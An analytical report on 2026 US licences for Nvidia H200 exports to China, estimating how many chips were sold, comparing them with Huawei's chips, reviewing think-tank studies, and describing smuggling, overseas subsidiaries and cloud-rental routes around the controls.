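Nvidia's fiscal quarter ended on 26 July, less than two weeks after Kessler testified. Its revenue for the quarter was $96.2 billion, so a small number of H200s would barely have affected it. Sales of 5,000 chips at $27,000 each would have come to $135 million, or about 0.1 percent of that revenue.

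When Nvidia reported those results on 26 August, it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter and assumed that none would come from data-center computing products in China. Yet ByteDance and Tencent reportedly already had their 20,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded some of those sales before 26 July, especially if it sold the chips to a server maker that delivered them later. Or it may have left them out of the forecast because it did not know whether Beijing would admit any more. The forecast had a margin of 2 percent either way, or about $2.2 billion, easily enough to cover those sales.

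By early November several major Chinese internet companies had received batches of about the same size, according to Reuters' sources.

### Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-center products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 40 times its licensed H20 sales in the previous financial year, but only 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

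Nvidia beat its $108 billion forecast by $7.8 billion, and sales of licensed Hopper chips to China made up nearly a third of that $7.8 billion. Without those sales, Nvidia would still have beaten the forecast by more than $5 billion.

Licensed chips were also a minority of what Chinese customers bought from Nvidia. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of the company's revenue, according to Inquisitr. If that share applies to the same quarter, they spent about $11 billion, and the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips was a little over a fifth of that. The rest would include gaming products and equipment that Chinese companies bought for use outside China.

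### How many chips that could be

Kress gave the value of the sales but not the number of chips. Dividing $2.4 billion by a price gives a rough estimate:

| Assumed price | Basis | Chips sold | Share of the 879,868 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | Reuters' sources on orders in December 2025 | 89,000 | 10% |
| $33,750 | The same price with the 25 percent duty added in full | 71,000 | 8% |

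If the price reported in December still applied, a range of roughly 70,000 to 90,000 chips is reasonable. Server prices give a partial check. Before it tripled to around $850,000 in October, the mainland price of an eight-chip server worked out to about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, which is close to the higher price in the table. The October price would imply fewer than 23,000 chips, but a reseller was asking that price during a shortage, so it is weak evidence of what Nvidia charged.

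The estimate also assumes that all the revenue came from H200s. If some came from H20s, which are presumably cheaper, the total number of chips would be higher but the number of H200s lower. If the revenue included other server components, Nvidia sold fewer chips than the table shows.

The estimate of 70,000 to 90,000 chips sold fits the reported deliveries fairly well. If each buyer received about 10,000 chips, that many would supply seven to nine companies, and BIS had cleared about ten by May.

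The $2.4 billion Nvidia recorded does not fit Reuters' report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times as much.

There are several possible explanations. Nvidia may have shipped chips to Hong Kong and kept ownership of them until a buyer could import them. US officials would count such chips as exported to China even though Nvidia had not sold them. Some may also have arrived after the quarter ended on 25 October, although half a million are unlikely to have arrived in about two weeks. Others may have reached Hong Kong without a licence, in which case they would not be part of Nvidia's licensed sales.

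The 600,000 figure could also be too high. Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that it had made only "limited shipments" under the H200 programme, which would be an unusual way to describe more than half a million chips. Its revenue figure is also more reliable than the 600,000 figure, since shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about its sales. Exporters had used about two-thirds of the approvals in the May records if Reuters was right about the stockpile and the chips were licensed, or about a tenth if Nvidia's sales give the more accurate count.

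### Whether "trivial" was accurate

Kessler was probably right when he called the shipments trivial on 14 July. BIS had recorded none two months earlier, and the Financial Times reported that the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent took place in the weeks before 18 August. That period could include mid-July, so some of the chips may have been in transit when he spoke.

His description was out of date within five weeks. The Next Web said in August that 20,000 chips were "no longer trivial" but still didn't amount to much of a market. By late October, Nvidia had probably sold several times that number.

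In November, Rasgon still described H200 shipments to China as "a rounding error" compared with the whole market. But in July, Beijing was considering a total of under 200,000 chips, according to a report relayed by The Straits Times. Sales of 70,000 to 90,000 would be at least a third of that total, although many of the chips may have stayed outside the mainland.

Kessler did not say publicly that BIS had already approved nearly 880,000 chips, so his testimony was less useful for judging what might happen next.

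### Why Nvidia stopped

Kress told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no revenue from them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. She gave no reason. The company also gave no reason on 19 November, when it responded to the release of the licence records by saying that "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China".

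China's import restrictions are the most obvious explanation for Nvidia's limited sales. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorised imports.

But Nvidia had already told investors in February and May that it did not know whether China would let the chips in. If that was still the only obstacle in November, Kress could easily have said so.

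Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before Kress spoke on 17 November, and members of Congress were asking why nobody had been punished over the smuggling of the company's chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Harvey Jones, the newly appointed chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

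Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported that the new management was much more cautious about China and that Nvidia's board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The sales made up only 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so giving them up would cost the company little, while continuing them would have invited more questions from Congress.

Both explanations are probably right. The import restrictions had left Nvidia with few sales to lose, and the pressure in Washington gave it a reason to announce that it had stopped shipping. Kress's statement shows only that shipments had ended by 17 November, and Nvidia may have sent its last chips weeks before that.

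Nvidia also did not say that BIS had withdrawn any licences. BIS licences usually last four years unless the agency sets a shorter term, so Nvidia could probably start shipping again without applying for new ones.

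## What the H200 adds to Chinese AI, and the dispute over selling it

Nvidia probably sold 70,000 to 90,000 H200s to China before it stopped shipping them, although BIS had approved nearly 880,000 American AI chips by May. Most studies of the policy, and most people arguing about it, assumed China would get hundreds of thousands of chips or more.

### The H200 and its rivals

On paper, the H200 is faster at arithmetic than any chip Huawei had on sale in 2026 but far behind the chips American companies were buying. The speeds below are for 8-bit numbers and exclude the gain from skipping zeros, so the H200's figure is half the one Nvidia advertises. The last column shows how many chips each maker's large systems connect with its fastest links.

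| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Chips joined by fast links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (PR / DT versions) | 1,000 | 128 / 144 | 1.6 / 4.0 | 8,192 (planned) |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | 384 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 72 |
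| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 288 | 22 | 72 |

Huawei's newest chip is slower than its predecessor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, suggested in a September 2026 report that a change in who makes Huawei's processors led to the slower design. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in the 910C, but Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment. Smaller processors are less likely to contain defects, so Huawei probably shrank the design to get more working chips.

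Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips. It seems to have given the 950PR a slower kind that Chinese factories can make in quantity. The 950PR therefore suits the first stage of inference, when a chip processes the user's question and depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. An H200 can read a model's weights three times as fast as the 950PR, which helps it produce the answer. Huawei planned to release the faster 950DT in the last quarter of 2026.

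The specifications probably overstate how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, says DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100. The H100 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H200, so the specifications would suggest about 76 percent. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, which affects training most. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reported that Chinese chips had begun to compete seriously in inference but fell short in training.

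Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, though each link has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. H200s are linked in groups of only eight, but a slower network can connect thousands of these groups for training. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of Nvidia-type chips still relied mainly on Hopper in December 2025.

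Small groups are a bigger handicap when a company wants to run a very large model quickly. Nvidia has claimed that a Blackwell system has 30 times the H200's performance in inference. IFP argued that this was a best case and made three adjustments:

1. Nvidia had Blackwell calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips can't do. AI companies were not yet using this ability at scale, so IFP divided the advantage by 2.
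2. Nvidia chose a task that needs many tightly linked chips. Hopper chips can in principle work in larger groups than eight, so IFP divided by 3.5.
3. A Blackwell costs more, so IFP divided by 2.5 to compare performance for the same money.

That leaves an advantage of 1.7 times. The second adjustment favors the H200 because it assumes a 256-chip Hopper system that Nvidia no longer seems to sell. Industry experts told IFP that H200s in groups of eight would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective than Blackwell for running large models at normal response speeds. IFP estimated that a Chinese company could match an American supercomputer for training by spending about 50 percent more on H200s.

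Prices also affect how the H200 competes with Huawei. Epoch AI assumed about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At the $27,000 that Reuters' sources quoted for an H200, $1,000 buys the following:

| Chip and price | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 113 |
| H200 at $27,000 | 73 |
| H200 at $33,750, with the 25 percent duty added in full | 59 |
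| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | 50 |

The American duty could cut the H200's advantage over Huawei's 950DT from 47 percent to 17 percent. A buyer might still pay extra for Nvidia's software and reliability, but the duty makes Huawei's chip look like better value than it otherwise would.

### From chips to trained models

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

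Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. Suppose a Chinese company received the apparent limit of 75,000 H200s and ran them all for 90 days with 16-bit numbers:

75,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds = about 230 trillion trillion operations

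Developers rarely publish this figure for their best models, so most comparisons rely on outside estimates. Commonly cited estimates are 21 trillion trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 500 trillion trillion for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3.3 trillion trillion, judging by the size and training data DeepSeek disclosed.

| Chips running for 90 days | Trillion trillion operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
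|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s, roughly what ByteDance reportedly received by August | 31 | 6% |
| 75,000 H200s | 230 | 46% |
| 879,868 chips, all counted as H200s | 2,700 | 5.4 times |
| 579,868 H200s and 300,000 AMD MI325Xs | 3,000 | 6 times |

The split in the last row uses the number of approved H200s given in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog. The rest would be AMD's MI325X, the only other product in the licence records. An MI325X does about a third more arithmetic than an H200, so the total is slightly higher than if all the chips were H200s. The blog is weak evidence, though four buyers at the limit of 75,000 chips per manufacturer would account for 300,000.

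At 30 percent utilisation, every total would be a quarter lower. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the totals, but IFP reported that most developers were still using 16-bit numbers in 2025.

With 75,000 H200s, a company could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about six and a half months. That would be a large step up from DeepSeek-V3, but the computing used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. At that rate, the equivalent of Grok 4 a year later would take about 2,100 trillion trillion operations to train, which would keep 75,000 H200s busy for more than two years.

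All the approved chips together could do it in about ten weeks, but no Chinese company could have used them that way. BIS divided them among many buyers, and even Tencent had approval for only 150,000. A company also needs chips for other work. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing power for research rather than for training and running the models it released, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

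On this scale, the reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent were useful but hardly transformative. In 90 days, 10,000 H200s could do one and a half times the computation used to train GPT-4, a model more than three years old. Researchers could also use them to test ideas on smaller models, where a few thousand good chips can help a great deal.

### What the studies predicted

In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment argued that the important question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The main studies differ largely because they assume different numbers of chips.

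McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export 3 million H200s to China in 2026, which he considered roughly consistent with China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. To avoid exaggerating the effect, he used high estimates of China's own production. He concluded that China would gain more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029.

IFP estimated that if China received no American chips, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 exports, that advantage would fall to between 1.3 and 4 times if developers used 8-bit numbers, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies fully used Blackwell's 4-bit capability. IFP assumed that the Chinese government would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies and that some smuggling of Blackwells would continue.

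*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calculated how many chips the January rule would allow to be sold to China. It estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers. The rule's limit is half of those American sales, or 850,000 chips, and adding AMD's chips brought the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used the same figure and expected a serious boost to China's most advanced AI.

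| Study | Chips assumed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 3 million | A boost of two to three years in China's supply of computing power |
| IFP, first study | No limit | US advantage falls from 21–49 times to 1.3–6.7 times |
| CNAS | 890,000 | More than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026 |
| IFP, after the January rule | Up to 1 million | About four times what Chinese factories would make in 2026 |

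CNAS and IFP disagreed mostly about Chinese chip production, not exports. CNAS averaged two outside estimates and got the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, while IFP's result implies about 250,000. Both figures now look too low, because by September Epoch AI expected Huawei alone to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s or H200s.

Huawei's use of slower memory probably explains much of the difference. One of the estimates in CNAS's average assumed that a shortage of HBM would limit production to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI counted 750,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips, which use a different kind of memory. These chips add a lot of arithmetic capacity to China's total, but they are much worse than H200s at producing long answers, so the new estimate makes China's position look somewhat stronger than it is.

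Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check of the predictions against what was actually sold. It expected Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s. The table compares that with Huawei's output plus various numbers of H200s:

| H200s added to Huawei's output | How many times larger Nvidia's output is |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 90,000, the upper estimate of what Nvidia sold | 24 |
| 600,000, the reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 16 |
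| 879,868, all the approved chips counted as H200s | 13 |
| 3 million, as McGuire assumed | 6 |

The comparison leaves out Google, AMD, the smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and rented computing power, and not all of Nvidia's chips go to American companies. Still, it shows how much the number of chips matters. The H200s that Nvidia sold added the equivalent of about a month of Huawei's output. All the approved H200s together would have added a year's worth, which is substantial, though less than McGuire's two to three years.

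The studies were right that Chinese companies wanted the chips. The companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million in December. But McGuire and IFP underestimated Beijing's willingness to refuse them. McGuire called China's rejection of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but when Washington offered the H200, Beijing held most of those back too. IFP expected companies to buy heavily because China had no rival to the H200 and had not restricted it. CNAS, writing after the January customs ban, warned that Beijing might keep imports uncertain to protect Huawei.

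Going by CNAS's sales figures, the reported approvals for AMD appear to exceed the January rule's limit. The figures imply that AMD had sold only about 73,000 MI325Xs worldwide, so the rule would have allowed about 31,000 to go to China. The 300,000 that BIS reportedly approved is nearly ten times that. The blog's figure may be wrong, AMD may have sold more chips than CNAS thought, or some chips may have been counted twice in the licences. The reported 579,868 H200s, by contrast, are well within CNAS's estimate of the limit.

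### Dependence on Nvidia and competition with Huawei

David Sacks and the administration argued that selling the H200 would keep Chinese companies on American technology and discourage Huawei from catching up. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the fullest case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), arguing that Nvidia's sales in China give Huawei more competition, send an American company some of the money Huawei would use to improve its chips, and keep Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

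Matt Pottinger, a White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, called the idea that the sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers a "fantasy". Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that Beijing "buys today to learn today" and intends to stop needing American chips as soon as it can. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies thought that imports would only give China time to finish switching to domestic chips.

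Some evidence supports the first half of the sellers' argument, that shutting Nvidia out helps its Chinese rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reported that Chinese makers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, found that Chinese chip development sped up as American controls tightened. Chinese chipmakers could have made these gains anyway, since Beijing was subsidising them and discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's products.

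It is much less clear that selling H200s would slow Huawei down. Epoch AI found that memory supply was the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026, and the tripling of H200 server prices in China suggests that buyers there wanted far more computing power than they could get. Under those conditions, Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, and an H200 adds to China's supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip. If Huawei were short of customers instead, every H200 sold to Alibaba might replace a Huawei sale.

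American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment therefore do more to hold Huawei back than H200 sales could. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output might stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. The argument that selling the H200 holds Huawei back would be stronger if Chinese factories solved the memory shortage, because Huawei would then need to win customers from Nvidia.

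The sellers have a stronger argument about software. Huawei's software improves when skilled AI developers use it and report its faults, and they have more reason to do so if they can't get Nvidia's chips. IFP accepted that this was plausible but thought it was too late to prevent. Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, even though DeepSeek had Nvidia chips and the work caused one of its training runs to fail.

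Beijing's behaviour in 2026 was the biggest problem for the sellers' theory. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Washington can't make Chinese companies depend on H200s if Beijing keeps the chips out. Beijing also preferred domestic chips for inference, which guaranteed Huawei a market however many H200s arrived for training.

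Even so, the policy never had a full test, because only about a tenth of the approved chips seem to have been sold. The orders for more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500s also suggest that Chinese companies will stay with Nvidia when they have the choice. If the aim was to keep them as customers, a chip less useful for training might achieve that with less risk. ITIF would have preferred H200 sales without the 25 percent charge, which it said undermined the policy. The price comparison with the 950DT supports that criticism, although most of the chips stayed in Hong Kong for other reasons.

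### Research money and scarce supply

ITIF also argued that sales to China would pay for research into Nvidia's next generations of chips. Any profitable sale would help do that, but Nvidia had little need for the money. Its $2.4 billion in licensed sales were 2 percent of one quarter's revenue, before subtracting whatever part of the duty it absorbed. Even selling 880,000 H200s at $27,000 each would have brought in about $24 billion, or about a fifth of that quarter's revenue.

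The argument about Nvidia's research budget would have been more persuasive if the company had been struggling to fund its research or find other customers. Instead it was planning to move from Blackwell to Rubin while selling almost no AI chips to China under licence. Future revenue matters too, since a company that loses China for good may face stronger Chinese competitors elsewhere, but this repeats the argument about Huawei, and the research budget adds little to it.

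Opponents worried that the sales would use up factory capacity and memory that Nvidia needed to make Blackwells for American customers. In January, CNAS quoted TSMC's chief executive as saying advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and reported that SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, had sold all its output for 2026.

How much this mattered depends on when Nvidia made the chips. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, about the combined number it later sold to China and left in Hong Kong. If most of the chips came from that stock, American buyers missed out on few Blackwells, though some might have bought the H200s themselves. But IAPS reported that Nvidia was going ahead with making more H200s for Chinese customers. Any new chips that ended up in the Hong Kong warehouses used scarce factory capacity without helping anybody.

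### The American lead

The administration defended the sales partly by pointing out that China would get an older chip while American companies moved on to better ones. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this idea "strategic obsolescence". Members of Congress from both parties were unconvinced. At a hearing in January, Gabe Amo, a Democrat, compared the decision to "handing our opponents our coordinates in the middle of a battle", according to BusinessWorld. Michael McCaul, a Republican, said that "you cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China", though he did not name the H200.

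In December 2025, the opponents had the stronger argument on this point. The H200 had more than six times the processing power of the H20, and American companies were still training leading models on Hopper chips. A company can also make up for an older chip's lower performance by buying more chips, which is why IFP expressed the disadvantage as extra cost, and a rich company with government support can pay 50 percent more.

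The administration's case for selling the H200 has improved with time. A Rubin does nearly nine times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so an H200 installed in late 2026 does less to close the gap with the United States than one installed a year earlier. CNAS, which opposed loosening the controls, similarly argued that the American lead widens if exports stay fixed while American computing power grows about threefold a year. Beijing's delays therefore reduced both the number of chips that arrived and their value.

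Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had been falling, so 80,000 H200s do not threaten the overall American lead. The chips could still help one Chinese developer keep up, because competition between AI models depends on what the best few companies can do rather than on national totals.

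McGuire also argued that plentiful H200s would let China build data centers around the world to compete with American cloud companies. The January rule weakens this argument, because a licensed H200 may be used only in China. The sales could still help indirectly if H200s met enough of the demand at home for Chinese companies to send Huawei's chips abroad. That seems unlikely to happen soon, because Chinese buyers are paying triple for scarce servers.

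CNAS feared that the H200 decision would lead to pressure to sell China better chips. So far Washington has not allowed Blackwell data-center chips into China, and in November it tightened the rules on remote access.

### Military use

Pottinger told Congress that H200s would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", and listed nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and intelligence among the uses. The Justice Department had made a similar point on 8 December 2025, a few hours before Trump announced the sales. It described H100s and H200s as "integral to modern military applications" when it announced that it had broken up a smuggling ring. The Office of Representative Amo (2026) published a letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick how he could reconcile that statement with the president's decision.

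The administration answered that the licences prohibited military use. But Chinese companies often do work for the armed forces without being part of them. CNAS cited CSET research finding that civilian companies with no declared state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from China's military. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the security services, so even a cloud company whose main business is shopping or video could be unable to refuse an official who wanted computing time.

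This supports caution more than it supports the assumption that every chip will reach the army. Civilian companies in the United States also do military work. CNAS noted that the Pentagon had contracts worth up to $800 million in total with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A contract to supply AI does not show which chips the supplier will use, and most of ByteDance's computing serves ordinary customers.

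The number of chips matters less for military use than for the American lead in AI. A military laboratory could analyse satellite images or train a drone's software with far fewer than 75,000 H200s. A few hundred might be enough, so even the "very few" that Kessler described in July could be useful. Two days after his testimony, FDD used this point to argue that limited sales still posed a serious risk.

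However, a laboratory that needs only a few hundred chips can also look for smuggled ones or use Huawei's. Refusing licences to large internet companies would make the laboratory's work harder and more expensive, but probably would not stop it. The H200 would be more useful to a military project that depended on a very large model, because few organisations in China could train one without a major company's help.

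Michael Horowitz, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out in CFR's collection that military competition might peak long before the commercial contest over AI is settled. Many American commanders believe that Xi wants China's forces to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. American chips are expected to be much further ahead by 2030, but that would help little in a conflict around 2027.

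The 2026 deliveries have not settled the question. The reported recipients were internet companies, and the reports describe no military use of the chips. But Tencent, one of the first two companies to receive a large batch, was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

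## How Chinese companies get Nvidia computing power without an H200 licence

Chinese companies have other sources of American computing power besides licensed H200s. Smugglers can divert chips to China, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can buy them for a data center abroad, or the company can rent time on someone else's chips. Chinese companies can also use these routes to get access to Blackwells, which the US government does not allow into China.

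| Route | US law before 2026 | US law at the end of 2026 | Evidence of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion to China | Illegal | Illegal, and sales to five more countries now need a licence | Perhaps 140,000 chips in 2024, with a very wide range |
| Purchases by subsidiaries abroad | Licence needed since November 2023, though exporters questioned this after May 2025 | Licence needed, as BIS confirmed on 31 May | No count; Nvidia's accounts suggest less than about $15 billion a year |
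| Remote access | Generally no licence needed | Licence needed for large amounts of computing power | No count |

### Diversion

A diversion can begin with an ordinary sale. For example, a company in Malaysia orders servers, tells the seller they will stay in Malaysia, and then ships them to China. Sending advanced chips to China without a licence was illegal before 2026 and still is. But for most of 2025 and 2026, a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could buy the chips without a licence, so BIS had no application to examine and depended on the seller to check the buyer.

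Smuggling is hidden, so any estimate of the total is rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is well above the 70,000 to 90,000 H200s that Nvidia probably sold under licence in 2026, but the bottom of the range is far below that figure.

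The multibillion-dollar smuggling indictment that Kessler mentioned to Congress in July concerned servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told the Commerce Department in early December to preserve its records on Super Micro. The indictment is an accusation, and the value of the alleged scheme does not show how many chips reached China.

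### Subsidiaries abroad and the 31 May guidance

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia can use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. US law has required a licence for such sales since 2023, but for about a year exporters were unsure whether BIS still enforced the requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how this happened:

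1. On 17 November 2023 BIS introduced the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.
2. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion rule moved this requirement, for the more powerful chips, into a new section that required licences worldwide.
3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule's new requirements.
4. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, because that was older than the AI Diffusion rule.

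BIS issued the guidance on a Sunday and presented it as a clarification. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described it as closing an opening that the Commerce Department had created a year earlier. BIS has the better legal argument, since it had suspended only what the AI Diffusion rule added, but it took a year to resolve real uncertainty.

By BIS's account, any company that sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence during that year broke the law, but the sale was legal if BIS had in fact suspended the requirement.

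Nobody has published a count of these sales. Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit because they sort customers by headquarters. Customers headquartered in China spent $19.7 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, or about $15 billion without the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold before the April 2025 restriction. That $15 billion includes gaming products and parts that Chinese server makers bought for other customers, so subsidiaries' AI chips probably accounted for much less. It could also miss servers that subsidiaries bought from Taiwanese or American manufacturers.

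### Chips the subsidiaries already had

The guidance also allowed "bona fide operators of data centers" to keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips "until further notice". They needed this permission because US export rules generally forbid anyone to use or service a product they know was exported illegally. If the licence requirement had applied all along, a subsidiary that had bought Blackwells without a licence might have had to switch them off, and a technician who repaired one of its servers could have broken the law.

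Bill Huizenga objected to this permission at the July hearing. His objection was weaker for smuggled chips, because the permission covers only operators "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with" the export rules, a test that a smuggler would struggle to meet. It was fairer for chips that subsidiaries had bought openly while the rules were unclear, since BIS did let them keep using those.

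BIS had a reason to be lenient towards buyers who had relied on its announcement, and a sudden shutdown could have hurt a data center's other customers. But an AI chip stays useful for years, so a company that bought several thousand Blackwells in early 2026 could keep training models on them long after BIS stopped further sales.

### Renting chips over a network

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could usually rent one. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A customer in Shanghai could run a program in a Malaysian data center and receive the results without any chip crossing a border.

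Restricting chip exports but not rentals makes much less sense for AI training than it did when regulators worried mainly about who possessed a computer. A developer can send its data to Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

Renting has disadvantages for the Chinese company. The operator can cut it off, the US government can put pressure on the operator, and China restricts what data can leave the country. Washington therefore worries less about a rented chip in Malaysia than about the same chip in Shenzhen, which a US official can't turn off.

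There is no public estimate of how much Nvidia computing power Chinese companies rent. Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips don't capture this, because the rented chips belong to someone else. A cloud company's contracts would show how much its Chinese customers use, but it has no general duty to publish them.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). US law generally allowed this at the time. American investigators are looking into the more serious suspicion that Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China.

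The Commerce and Justice departments published a joint account of the Megaspeed case on 16 November 2026. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Commerce agents and Singapore's authorities inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it, and the Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation. The departments promised action over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which suggests they had not yet established whether there was any.

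Singapore confirmed that it had investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers. The company had declared Malaysia as the servers' destination, but they may have gone on from there to somewhere else. Malaysia said it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips from its territory.

Press reports disagree about how much money was involved. According to a headline from The Information, the publisher of *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cited reports that she had helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Those totals are about three and five times Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales. Neither total measures how many chips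 physically entered China, and chips that stayed in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent were not diverted in the legal sense.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and testimony

Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training AI models in Southeast Asian data centres. The companies typically leased capacity from data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese firms.

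Huang was soon chief executive again. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. On 1 December, when two House committees questioned him under oath, the Republican majority's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) described Nvidia as a business he "currently runs".

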